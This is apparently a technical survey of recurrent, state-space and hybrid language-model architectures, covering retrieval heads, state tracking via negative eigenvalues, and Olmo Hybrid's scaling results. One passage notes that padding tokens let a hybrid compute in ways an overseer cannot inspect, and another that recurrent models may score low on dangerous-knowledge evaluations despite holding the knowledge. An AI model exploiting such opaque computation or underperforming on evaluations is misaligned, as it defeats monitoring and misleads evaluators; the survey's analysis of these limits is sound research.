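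In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues compared a transformer, a Mamba and a hybrid, each with about 1.3 billion weights, on questions that required two paragraphs from Wikipedia. They kept 350 questions that all three models answered correctly when given just those two paragraphs, then mixed in up to six irrelevant ones. Mamba's accuracy fell the most, and the hybrid did much better than Mamba with only four attention layers. When the two relevant paragraphs always came last, all three models' accuracy stayed stable, so input length did not cause the drop.

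### The heads that do the looking up

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for the parts of trained models that retrieve information from the prompt (*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*). They started with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which state-space models score lower than their knowledge would suggest. To answer a question, a model has to recognise the right option and retrieve its letter from the prompt.

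Transformers look up earlier information using two kinds of attention head. A gather head collects the content of a segment, such as "B. Access Point", into the vector at the segment's last token, usually the line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the answer position compares these vectors and takes most of its output from the best match. Mamba models learn the same two stages, but their heads also pick up neighbouring tokens, so the models have to combine several weak heads.

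To isolate the mechanism, Bick and colleagues removed the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, and kept one gather head and one aggregate head in the last two remaining layers. This model scored 66% on MMLU and 39% on tests of knowledge that don't require picking a letter. Switching off either head reduced the MMLU score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, but left the knowledge score unchanged.

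The full model has backups, so damaging it takes more removals. The next table gives scores before and after the researchers disabled the 30 heads that mattered most for recall. SWDE tests how well a model extracts facts from web pages, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Llamba is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, and Zamba2 is a hybrid.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Knowledge tests |
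|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 → 38.7 | 27.3 → 7.8 | 90.8 → 74.0 | 68.5 → 64.4 |
| Zamba2-7B | 65.1 → 54.0 | 60.5 → 18.4 | 91.7 → 43.7 | 70.6 → 67.3 |
| Llamba-8B | 60.7 → 58.1 | not tested | 20.0 → 18.1 | 69.1 → 68.2 |

Llamba loses little, but its SWDE score was already low. Its knowledge score matches Llama's, but its extraction score is less than a quarter of Llama's. A recurrent model can therefore score badly on a multiple-choice or document-based test even when it has learned the relevant facts. This is a problem for evaluations of dangerous knowledge, because evaluators could wrongly take a low score as reassurance.

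Recurrent models' weakness at looking up earlier information is concentrated in very few layers. Bick and colleagues built a Mamba-2 copy of Llama one layer at a time, and it scored 33% on MMLU. Replacing the copy's layer 17 with Llama's original, which contains two strong aggregate heads, raised the score to 50%. Most other replacements left the score unchanged or lowered it.

Hybrids do the aggregating in their attention layers. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three hybrids, and retrieval fell to 0%. They concluded that retrieval depends on attention alone, which later work contradicts. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that retrieval in Qwen3.5-9B first appears at a single attention layer more than halfway up, but that removing the first block of recurrent layers also destroys it. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that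 in four of seven hybrids, retrieval can continue past the last attention layer.

Models relying on recurrent memory alone also tend to mistake related words for ones they were given. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested two hybrids by giving them a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asking whether "sleep" was on it. The models correctly answered no when they had only the attention cache, but often answered yes when they had only the recurrent state. With only the recurrent state, they rarely answered yes for absent words unrelated to the list, so the state had kept the list's topic but not its exact words.

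### Reading twice, training for recall and adding attention

The easiest fix is to give the model the document and the question, then both again. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle to explain why this should help. In the puzzle, a model reads two lists and names the item they share. It has to remember the first list while it reads the second, so it needs less memory if the shorter list comes first. The question is like the short list, and the document is like the long one. On the second reading, the model already has the question and can ignore most of the document.

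Reading the input twice raised scores by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models and six tests. Transformers also read the document before they see the question, and they improved too. Among models of 1.3 billion weights trained on the same 50 billion tokens, the transformer rose from 47.8% to 57.8% and Mamba from 34.7% to 46.5%, so the gap between them shrank only from 13.1 points to 11.3. The inputs were short, at most about 1,000 tokens before doubling. In phone-book tests by Yarden and colleagues, Mamba-2 got worse on long books even when the name was given first, which suggests that reading twice will not always work.

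Enlarging the state costs memory, and models don't fully use the state they have. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore changed the training. During the last fifth of it, they copied some sentences to later places in the same text and gave extra weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a long context. Averaged over four recurrent designs, accuracy rose by 18.5 points on extracting facts and 5.2 on answering questions, while general prediction got somewhat worse. A Kimi Delta Attention model that had this training from the start reached 48.9% on extraction, close to the 52.1% of a transformer with standard training. (The transformer improves with the same treatment, so this doesn't make the two equal.)

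Adding attention helps more. In *Zoology*, a convolutional model of about 350 million weights with three attention layers predicted text better than a transformer of the same size. Applying those layers only to tokens that had already appeared in the text still closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens. Applying them to random tokens didn't help, so the benefit comes from the lookups.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) shows that a hybrid model can keep most of a transformer's retrieval ability with very few attention heads. The researchers ranked the 512 attention heads of a one-billion-weight Llama by how much recall fell when each was removed, kept the top ten and trained recurrent heads to imitate the rest. On a group of tests that rely on retrieval, this hybrid reached 95% of the original's average score, compared with 49% for a version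 with no attention heads. They could then cut each recurrent head's state to an eighth of its size with limited loss of performance. Much of the large state in purely recurrent models apparently compensates for poor lookup.

Later training can undo the repair. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes hybrids that lose long-range recall after fine-tuning on chains of thought, so recall test results from the base model may not hold for the reasoning model a developer releases.

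### Recall at long context

The usual long-context test hides a fact, the needle, in irrelevant text and asks the model for it. On small models, the results often reflect how the attention layers encode position. In *Don't Read Everything* (2026), a transformer with 1.3 billion weights scored highest on the hardest version, where the needle is a long random identifier, up to its training length of about 2,000 tokens, but it scored zero at 8,000. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) finds that a transformer and several ordinary hybrids of 1.5 billion weights did worse than purely recurrent models on texts longer than those in training. Their attention layers used rotary position encoding that was not adjusted for longer texts, so these failures are weak evidence about memory.

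With suitable training, a hybrid's disadvantage in lookup can disappear. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) gives scores at 128,000 tokens for models that had further training. When the models had to find several needles at once, a hybrid with linear attention found 99.4% and a model with full attention found 95.6%. Testers therefore don't need to make allowances for a hybrid's architecture on this kind of lookup.

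Hybrids can still do poorly when the information is less tidy than in needle tests. *Anchor* (2026) includes a test of fuzzy recall, in which keys and values can each span several tokens. A transformer scored 55.7%, while a plain hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer scored 37.7%. Another hybrid had the same proportion of attention layers, but its recurrent layers shared one state, and it scored 67.9%. The proportion of attention layers alone therefore doesn't predict how well a hybrid will recall information.

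## Tracking a state through a sequence of changes

In copying and recall, the answer is somewhere in the input and the model has to find it. In state tracking, the answer may not appear anywhere, and the model has to work it out from a series of changes. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4:

A B C D E → C B A D E → C B E D A → C D E B A

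Five cups can stand in 120 different orders. Mathematicians call the 120 rearrangements, together with the rule for combining them, the permutation group S5 (unrelated to S4, the state-space model). The word problem for a group is to take a list of its elements and find the single element that has the same effect as applying all of them in order. Predicting the final order of the cups is the word problem for S5.

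### Why five cups

Tracking the cups in a shell game, instead of the balls, is NC1-complete, meaning that every other problem in NC1 translates into it. David Barrington proved this in the 1980s by showing that sequences of swaps can simulate logic gates.

Take two true-or-false inputs, x and y, and look for a list of moves that changes the order of the cups only if both are true. Let x control the swap of positions 1 and 2, and let y control the swap of positions 2 and 3. Make x's swap, then y's, then x's again, then y's again. If x is false, only y's two swaps happen, and they cancel out. If y is false, x's two swaps cancel out. If both are true, the first three cups end up in a new order:

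A B C → B A C → B C A → C B A → C A B

That is an AND gate. In a larger formula one gate has to feed another, and the recipe for this is "do P, do Q, undo P, undo Q". With three cups the recipe works only once. The first gate produces a rotation such as C A B, and two rotations of three cups give the same result in either order, so at the next level the moves cancel. Four cups allow one more level, and five is the smallest number that allows nesting to any depth. Each level makes the list of moves about four times longer, but NC1 circuits have only logarithmic depth, so the list stays manageable.

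Ordinary tasks can contain the same problem. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues give examples from Python code that swaps variables, stories in which people trade coins, and chess. In the chess example, a black rook and four black queens stand side by side, and a sequence of twelve legal moves swaps two of them. Tracking the board is therefore NC1-complete if the record gives only the start and target square of each move. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. They also found that one published format for tracking objects in a story is not NC1-complete, while a reworded version is. The theory can therefore apply to one test but not to another that looks similar to an evaluator.

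### The theorem about S4 and Mamba

A recurrent model updates its state after every token, so it might seem well suited to the cups. Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba nevertheless stay within TC0, as transformers with a fixed number of layers do. The proof starts by writing out the state as a sum, where b_t is the new material at step t:

h_t = b_t + A_t b_(t-1) + A_t A_(t-1) b_(t-2) + ...

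Threshold circuits can add many terms in constant depth, so the difficult part is multiplying the matrices. In S4, each product is a power of one fixed matrix. In Mamba, the matrices only scale entries, so computing a product means multiplying lists of ordinary numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product, but they can't multiply long lists of arbitrary matrices unless TC0 equals NC1.

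The cup problem is hard because the result of a series of swaps depends on their order, whereas scaling by 3 and then by 5 gives the same result as scaling by 5 and then by 3. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then S4, Mamba and fixed-depth transformers must all fail on some sequence of swaps. The proof holds even if the models' numerical precision increases with the length of the input, though real models have fixed precision.

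Merrill and colleagues tested models on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Tracking these is also NC1-complete. For comparison, they used two other groups of 60 elements. One was addition on a 60-hour clock, where the order of the steps doesn't matter. In the other, order matters but the problem is still in TC0. During training, the models received the correct running answer at every position, which makes the task easier to learn.

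The researchers then looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy at each sequence length. For transformers, S4 and Mamba, that number grew with sequence length on both groups where order matters. Transformers needed at least as many layers as the other two, and often more. The theorem predicts this growth for the NC1-complete group but can't explain it for the TC0 group.

### Keeping the latest value

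Mamba and transformers share an upper limit, but they don't have the same abilities below it. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, examine a task called flip-flop, in which a model has to remember the most recent bit that came with a "write" instruction:

write 1, ignore 0, ignore 1, read → 1

Mamba can keep track of the most recently written bit exactly, in a sequence of any length. On a write, it multiplies the old state by 0 and stores the new bit, and on any other input it multiplies the state by 1, which leaves it unchanged. A transformer has to give nearly all its attention to the latest write and almost none to earlier writes that look the same, so it depends heavily on how it encodes position.

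A one-layer Mamba reached zero errors after about 1,400 training steps, even when the write it had to recall was further back than usual. In an earlier study, transformers still made occasional errors after 10,000 steps. An agent reading a log in which one setting changes many times faces much the same task.

Sarrof and colleagues also worked out exactly which finite-state problems a model like Mamba can track when its numbers have fixed precision. It can track the "star-free" problems, which are all those that don't require counting in cycles, as is needed to tell odd from even or keep track of the day of the week. They trained Mamba on 27 artificial languages using strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested it on strings of 51 to 100. Mamba stayed accurate on all 11 star-free languages, where transformers had mixed results, but did badly on the finite-state languages that require cyclic counting.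 On languages that need a counter with no upper limit, Mamba did well at the training lengths, but transformers did better on longer strings.

The simplest cyclic problem is parity, the light-switch problem. It lies in TC0, but Mamba still can't solve it at every length. Consider an input that consists only of flips. Each flip multiplies the state by the same number between 0 and 1 and adds the same amount, so the state creeps towards a fixed value, and rounding eventually makes it stop moving. The light, however, keeps changing. (If the multiplier is exactly 1, the state can keep a running count, but then the model has to tell odd from even for ever larger numbers, which its other layers can't do reliably.)

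The same argument applies to the cups. If someone swaps cups 1 and 2 over and over, their order alternates just as the light does. A Mamba with fixed-precision numbers therefore fails at the cup problem even with only two cups, whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

### From averaging to swapping

A negative multiplier solves parity. If the state starts at 0 and each flip applies h_t = 1 − h_(t-1), the state runs 1, 0, 1, 0 for as long as the flips continue. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to DeltaNet, whose transition matrix is I − β k k^T.

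Take a state with two entries, a and b, and the key k = (1, −1)/√2, which has length one. Then

k k^T = [ ½ −½ ; −½ ½ ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Ordinary DeltaNet allows β up to 1, which gives

I − k k^T = [ ½ ½ ; ½ ½ ], so (a, b) becomes ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2)

With β = 2 the result is

I − 2 k k^T = [ 0 1 ; 1 0 ], so (a, b) becomes (b, a)

If the state holds 7 and 3, the first matrix turns it into 5 and 5, and no later step can recover which entry was the 7. The second matrix turns it into 3 and 7.

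In both cases the sum a + b stays the same, while the difference a − b is multiplied by 1 − β. This factor is an eigenvalue, the amount by which a matrix stretches a direction without turning it. When β is between 0 and 1, the difference can only shrink. At β = 2 the eigenvalue is −1, so the difference changes sign and the two entries trade places. Grazzi and colleagues proved that no linear recurrent model with fixed precision can solve parity if all its eigenvalues are zero or positive real numbers. This rules out both ordinary DeltaNet and Mamba. They solved the problem by doubling β, as Olmo Hybrid does, which requires no extra computation.

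Tracking five cups takes a state of five numbers. A key with 1/√2 at one position, −1/√2 at another and zeros elsewhere swaps those two entries and leaves the rest alone, so a single DeltaNet layer can follow any sequence of swaps. A token that rearranges all five cups at once is harder, because it can amount to up to four swaps and DeltaNet applies only one such matrix per token. Grazzi and colleagues proved that models with enough of these matrices per token can recognise every regular language, meaning every language that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise. The number of layers in their construction can grow exponentially with the number of states, so it may be impractical for large machines. Mamba with negative multipliers can solve parity, but it only scales entries, so the TC0 bound still applies.

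RWKV-7's update is more flexible. It erases and writes under different keys and can treat each channel of the state differently. It can also copy one entry over another, which no sequence of swaps can do because swaps never erase an entry. In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that one layer can track swaps of five elements, and that a constant number of layers can recognise any regular language, however many states its automaton has.

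The downloadable RWKV-7 models don't have this full ability. In a footnote, Peng and colleagues say they allowed only part of the negative range because training had been unstable. The paper's formulas imply that no eigenvalue in these models can be below about −0.45. Each time such a layer flips the sign of part of its state, it also shrinks that part to less than half its size, so after twenty flips less than a millionth is left.

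Merrill and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 as hybrids that lack the doubled β. Without it, the transition matrices in their recurrent layers can't have negative eigenvalues, so those layers can average two entries but can't swap them. Attention layers, and any reasoning the models write out, may still help them track a state, so a proof about the recurrent layers alone doesn't show what the whole model can do.

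Even with the full range, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 remain inside PNC1, a class that contains NC1 but probably not all of P. Under standard conjectures, they therefore cannot solve problems like the long spreadsheet of true-or-false cells.

### What training finds

Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In the table, a score of 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Each arrow shows how the score changes when negative eigenvalues are allowed. The arithmetic task is to compute a long sum modulo a small number, which means the total wraps around to 0 each time it reaches that number.

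| Model | Parity | Clock arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.10 → 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0.02 → 1.00 | 0.31 → 0.97 |

These results are the best of three runs, so they show what training can achieve but not how well it typically does. Still, they fit the theory closely. Both models gain the ability to compute parity, but only DeltaNet, which can mix entries of its state, does well at arithmetic.

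The tests on five objects also fit. When each token was a single swap, DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task with one layer, while ordinary DeltaNet with five layers was accurate only slightly beyond the training length of 32. When each token could be any of the 120 rearrangements, every model failed, even on sequences of 30 tokens. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens gave DeltaNet the extra steps it needed, and a five-layer version stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements. A test of state tracking can therefore give opposite results for the same architecture, depending on how the tester splits the changes into tokens.

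The right eigenvalues don't guarantee that a model can track state. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) describes a design called H-LRU that has negative and even complex eigenvalues but couldn't solve the rearrangement tasks. Other designs in the study did better as they mixed larger blocks of the state, and the tasks got harder as the number of objects rose from three to five.

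The benefit for ordinary language is much smaller. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 340 million and 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. The versions with negative eigenvalues predicted code and mathematics better, but were slightly worse on the validation text. The smaller model averaged 45.8% on common-sense tests with negative eigenvalues and 46.1% without. Training was stable, unlike in the RWKV-7 experiments, so that instability may be specific to RWKV-7's design or training.

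### Following variables in Python

The experiments so far gave models a list of changes and the correct state after each one. Language models instead learn by predicting the next token of a text, and most texts mention the current state only occasionally. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the cup problem into records of Python sessions. Each session has five variables, a series of commands that shuffle their values, and occasional print statements that show the value of one variable. The print statements never show all five values at once, since that would let the model forget all the earlier commands.

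They trained three models of 280 million weights from scratch on 15,000 such sessions, with up to 64 commands and up to 8 commands between prints. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables in all five training runs and remained accurate on sessions of 128 commands with 16 between prints. Ordinary DeltaNet and the transformer did not learn to track them. The commands could rearrange all five values at once. DeltaNet had failed at this when each rearrangement was a single token, but a line of Python takes several tokens, so the model probably had enough steps to make the swaps one at a time.

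Siems and colleagues then found one head in the successful model, in layer 12, that consistently set its factor to 2, the value that produces a swap. When they restricted that head to the ordinary range, the model could no longer track the variables. Restricting any other head in that layer made no difference. This is unusually direct evidence that the model learned the mechanism described in the theory, since it could in principle have solved these sessions some other way.

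A pretrained transformer also struggled. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a transformer with 600 million weights, on sessions of 64 commands. On simple swaps it depended on frequent prints, and its accuracy fell quickly as they were reduced from every command to every fourth. It failed to learn the full rearrangements. The model was small and wrote no reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how a frontier model would do on the same code if it could write down the variables as it went.

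Studies differ widely in how often their training data reveals the state, which makes their results hard to compare. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) uses a harsher design, in which the model is given only the final arrangement of five objects to learn from. It trains on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps and is tested on sequences of up to 80.

### Code with unknown steps

Real programs often contain steps whose outcome the reader can't see. Take this line:

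if random() < 0.5: x, y = y, x

After it, a careful reader should consider both orders equally likely. If a later print statement shows the value of x, the reader can rule out one order. The same problem arises when code calls an outside service, or when a model skips a long loop and guesses the result.

Ruling out possibilities involves division, and a linear update can't divide by its own state. Siems and colleagues illustrate this with three possible states. The system starts in state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. A random step then moves it to state 1 with probability one half, and otherwise leaves it where it is. Finally, the program rules out state 1.

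Correct probabilities: (0, ½, ½) → (½, ¼, ¼) → (0, ½, ½)

Linear update: (0, ½, ½) → (½, ¼, ¼) → (0, ¼, ¼)

A linear layer can set the first entry to zero, but it can't rescale the other two so that they sum to one. A later layer can rescale them when it reads the state, so this isn't a problem after one round. But the numbers halve in every round, and after about 150 rounds they are too small for a 32-bit format to represent. Multiplying by a fixed number each round isn't a general solution, because the correct factor depends on the current probabilities.

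A more compact method stores the probability that each position holds each value. For five variables, this takes 25 numbers instead of 120. A print statement can set an entry to 1, which stops it from fading. But values that the program never prints can still fade, even when a reader could work them out by elimination.

Siems and colleagues' proof covers only these two ways of storing the probabilities, so another linear method might avoid the problem. In principle, such a method exists for any fixed precision, because the model could treat every possible set of rounded probabilities as a separate state. For ten variables, with each probability rounded to one of ten levels, that would take about 10^81 states. The difficulty disappears if the program regularly prints all its variables. Siems and colleagues did not test any of this on real code.

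### The case for nonlinear recurrence

A nonlinear layer can rescale its state at every step, and it can track any finite-state system. M2RNN, the nonlinear layer from Mishra and colleagues, updates its state as follows:

H_t = f_t H_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) tanh(H_(t-1) W + k_t v_t^T)

The number f_t, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state survives. The tanh keeps the new part from growing without limit, and the matrix W, which is the same for every token, mixes the entries. Older nonlinear networks stored their state as a single vector, and Mishra and colleagues argue that this small state was the main reason those networks predicted text poorly. M2RNN stores a matrix, as linear recurrent models do.

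One experiment compared four recurrent designs on tracking rearrangements of three objects, with training sequences of length 128 and test sequences of up to 512. M2RNN and the GRU, an older nonlinear network, kept their accuracy at 99.5% or above. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues didn't learn the task, which fits the theory, because rotating three objects takes two swaps and this layer makes only one per token. Gated DeltaProduct, a variant that makes two swaps per token, can in theory solve the task at any length. It was nearly perfect up to length 256, but its accuracy fell on longer sequences because training hadn't found the general solution.

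Mishra and colleagues also trained hybrids on 100 billion tokens. Each hybrid has 7 billion weights, of which about 1.1 billion are active for each token, and one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and average accuracy on ten standard tests.

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 14.94 | 61.8% |
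| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 13.51 | 64.6% |
| Same, with one M2RNN layer | 13.07 | 65.8% |
| M2RNN hybrid | 13.00 | 65.6% |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 13.10 | 65.0% |

The single M2RNN layer slowed training by less than 6%. Mishra and colleagues credit the gains to the more expressive update, but the Mamba-2 row makes that doubtful. Mamba-2 layers can't solve parity, let alone follow five cups, but the hybrid built from them predicts text better than the Gated DeltaNet hybrid and comes within 0.1 of the one built from M2RNN.

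## Olmo Hybrid, a test of the theory at seven billion parameters

Olmo Hybrid, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2026, is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether expressivity helps a large model. Ai2 had already trained Olmo 3 7B, a transformer of nearly the same size. Merrill and colleagues changed the architecture and kept most other things the same. Ai2 says it tried hybrids at this scale because of the theory.

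### Following a pointer that moves

The paper's main theoretical example is a task called state-based recall, which combines state tracking with lookup. This is a shortened version of its code example:

```
bits = [0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0]
a, b, c, d, e = 4, 0, 2, 5, 3
a, c = c, a
c, d = d, c
a, e = e, a
assert bits[a] == ?
```

Each of the five variables is a pointer that holds a position in the list, counting from 0. After the three swaps, a is 3. Position 3 holds a 0, so the answer is 0. The model has to follow the swaps to find the right position, and it needs access to the whole list because the pointer could end up at any position.

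Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet, with the negative eigenvalues that allow swaps, can solve this problem for any list and any number of swaps. Either kind of layer can come first. If the recurrent layers come first, they swap the pointers, and attention then fetches the bit at position a. If attention comes first, it fetches the bits for all five pointers (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the recurrent layers swap those bits instead.

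Neither attention layers nor recurrent layers can do this task alone. If the list has a 1 in first place and 0 everywhere else, finding bits[a] means determining whether a ended up pointing to the first place. This is the shell game again, so a fixed-depth transformer must fail at some length if TC0 and NC1 differ. Without the swaps, the task is plain recall, and a recurrent model with a fixed-size state must fail at that once the list is long enough, whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ.

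*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) removes the conjecture from the transformer half as well. In its task, a model reads a string of bits and then a position, and has to return the bit at that position, flipped if the string contains an odd number of ones. One Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can do this without a scratchpad. Attention alone needs a scratchpad that grows as a power of the input length, and a purely recurrent model needs almost one bit of state per bit of input, however long its scratchpad is. The result assumes that numbers keep the same number of bits however long the input gets, which is stricter than the assumption in Merrill and colleagues' work, where the number of bits can grow slowly. Each bit appears in the input as two tokens, so the construction doesn't need negative eigenvalues and also applies to designs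 like Qwen3-Next.

Recurrent layers don't help with everything. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies a task in which the model applies a series of functions, each to the result of the one before. Linear-attention layers bring only a marginal gain on this task, even when there are exponentially more of them than full-attention layers.

### Hybrids with padding

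The second theorem concerns padding tokens, which are blank tokens added after the input. They give every layer more positions to compute at. If the number of blanks can grow as a power of the input length, transformers of fixed depth solve exactly the problems in TC0. Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids with the same padding solve every problem in NC1.

The proof uses Barrington's result that any NC1 problem translates into a list of swaps of five objects. Attention layers do the translation and place one swap at each blank position. Gated DeltaNet layers then carry out the swaps in order. With enough blanks, one fixed hybrid can therefore work out whether a long formula of "and" and "or" is true. No padded transformer can do this at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

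If the number of blanks grows as the square of the input length, an input of 1,000 tokens needs a million of them. The result matters for monitoring because an overseer can't learn anything about the computation from blank tokens. However, it only establishes that suitable weights exist, and the paper's experiments don't include padding.

### Small models trained on the task

Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer models to see whether training finds a solution to state-based recall. The hybrid had three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. The training examples had up to 64 swaps and a list of 64 bits. Guessing scores 50% on this task.

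| Swaps and list length | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82.0% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |
| 16 | 73.8% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| 64 | 62.9% | 78.1% | 100% | 61.3% |
| 128 | 54.3% | 63.7% | 100% | 57.0% |

At 128 swaps, the models rank in the order we would expect from the theorem. These results come from the best runs out of many, chosen by their score on the hardest setting.

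But the theorem doesn't explain why the other models failed so early. It allows a transformer to be right on every input with four swaps, yet this one was wrong 18% of the time. The recurrent model failed on lists of 128 bits, although each of its layers had a state of at least 16,000 numbers. As with copying, the failures begin far below the lengths at which the proofs apply, so something about training must cause them.

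### The large run

Three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 use sliding-window attention, which reaches back only 4,096 tokens, and the rest use full attention. Olmo Hybrid replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, so three recurrent layers alternate with one full-attention layer.

Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer tokens, and matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer. On six other benchmarks, it needed 19% to 58% fewer tokens. Ai2 (2026) announced the model with the headline "2× data efficiency", which fits the MMLU result but not the smaller reductions.

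The next table compares the two models after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data. LBPP is a set of Python programming problems.

| Test | Pretraining: Olmo 3 | Pretraining: Olmo Hybrid | Mid-training: Olmo 3 | Mid-training: Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
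| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| LBPP | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepMind mathematics | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

After pretraining, the hybrid was worse than Olmo 3 at code, with an LBPP score less than half as high. Mid-training closed most of the gap. The early losses fit poorly with a theory whose main example is running code, but they don't refute it, because these tests mostly involve writing short programs, which is a different skill from tracing a long one.

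The two runs also differ in more than architecture. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, the model card, lists a different learning-rate schedule and an improved data mix, which Ai2 had made for the larger Olmo 3 32B. For mid-training, Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with the transformer's 6.8 billion. Merrill and colleagues saw similar early trends in a trial with the original data mix, but no full-length run isolates the architecture, so we cannot tell how much of the 49% comes from the recurrent layers.

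### Long inputs

On RULER, a collection of long-context tests, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the models used different methods to adapt their attention layers to long texts. One method, YaRN, rescales the rotary position encoding, while the other, DroPE, removes it.

| Model | Method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
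| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

When both models use YaRN, the hybrid leads by 6.0 points at 64,000 tokens. Switching the hybrid to DroPE adds the other 8.1. Merrill and colleagues suggest that DroPE suits hybrids because the recurrent layers keep track of word order by themselves. That is plausible, but they give no score for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so the transformer might have gained as much. The 6-point lead is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists Olmo 3's score on this test as 67.8, 3 points lower than the score used here.

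The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid replaced attention layers with a short window, which make up three quarters of Olmo 3's layers. At 64,000 tokens, those layers could directly access less than a tenth of the text. The 6-point difference therefore shows that recurrence does better than a short window in those layers, but not that it would do better than full attention. This matters less for MMLU, where most questions fit inside the window.

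Falcon Mamba, a recurrent model with no attention, does much worse. It has a similar number of parameters and was trained on a similar number of tokens, but it scored 23.8 at a context length of 16,000 tokens and 0 at 64,000. Its training data was different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the direction of the difference matches the recall results for smaller models.

### From expressivity to scaling

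Merrill and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison on smaller models. They trained transformers, Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids of roughly 60 million to one billion parameters on the same data, with five token budgets for each size. Then they fitted the usual formula for how loss falls with scale:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and a smaller B means the model needs less data. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B is 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The 95% intervals don't overlap, and the paper treats this as its most reliable scaling result.

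A lower B doesn't guarantee a lower loss, however, because the same fit gives the hybrid a higher E. For 7 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, the published coefficients give

transformer: 1.55 + 0.455 + 0.149 = 2.154

hybrid: 1.58 + 0.444 + 0.132 = 2.156

The difference is smaller than the rounding error, so this fit predicts a tie at the size of the real run, despite finding a clear difference in B. The fit that lets the exponents vary predicts losses of 2.16 for the transformer and 2.14 for the hybrid, close to the actual 2.17 and 2.14. It also projects that a transformer of 7 billion parameters needs 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach a given loss. But the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.91 to 3.47, which includes values below 1, where the hybrid would need more tokens, so this fit is too uncertain to establish a gain.

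Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation for why the ability to track swaps would make a model better at exam questions. They start from an existing model of scaling in which language consists of many separate tasks, a few common and most rare, and a language model learns each task once it has seen enough examples. If the architecture can't express a task, the model can still approximate it by memorising cases, but that takes more examples and perhaps more parameters. A more expressive architecture has to approximate fewer tasks, so its loss falls faster.

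In the simplest version, a task takes T examples if the architecture can express it and T′ if it can't. If ε is the share of tasks it can't express, then

B is proportional to (1 − ε) T^0.22 + ε T′^0.22

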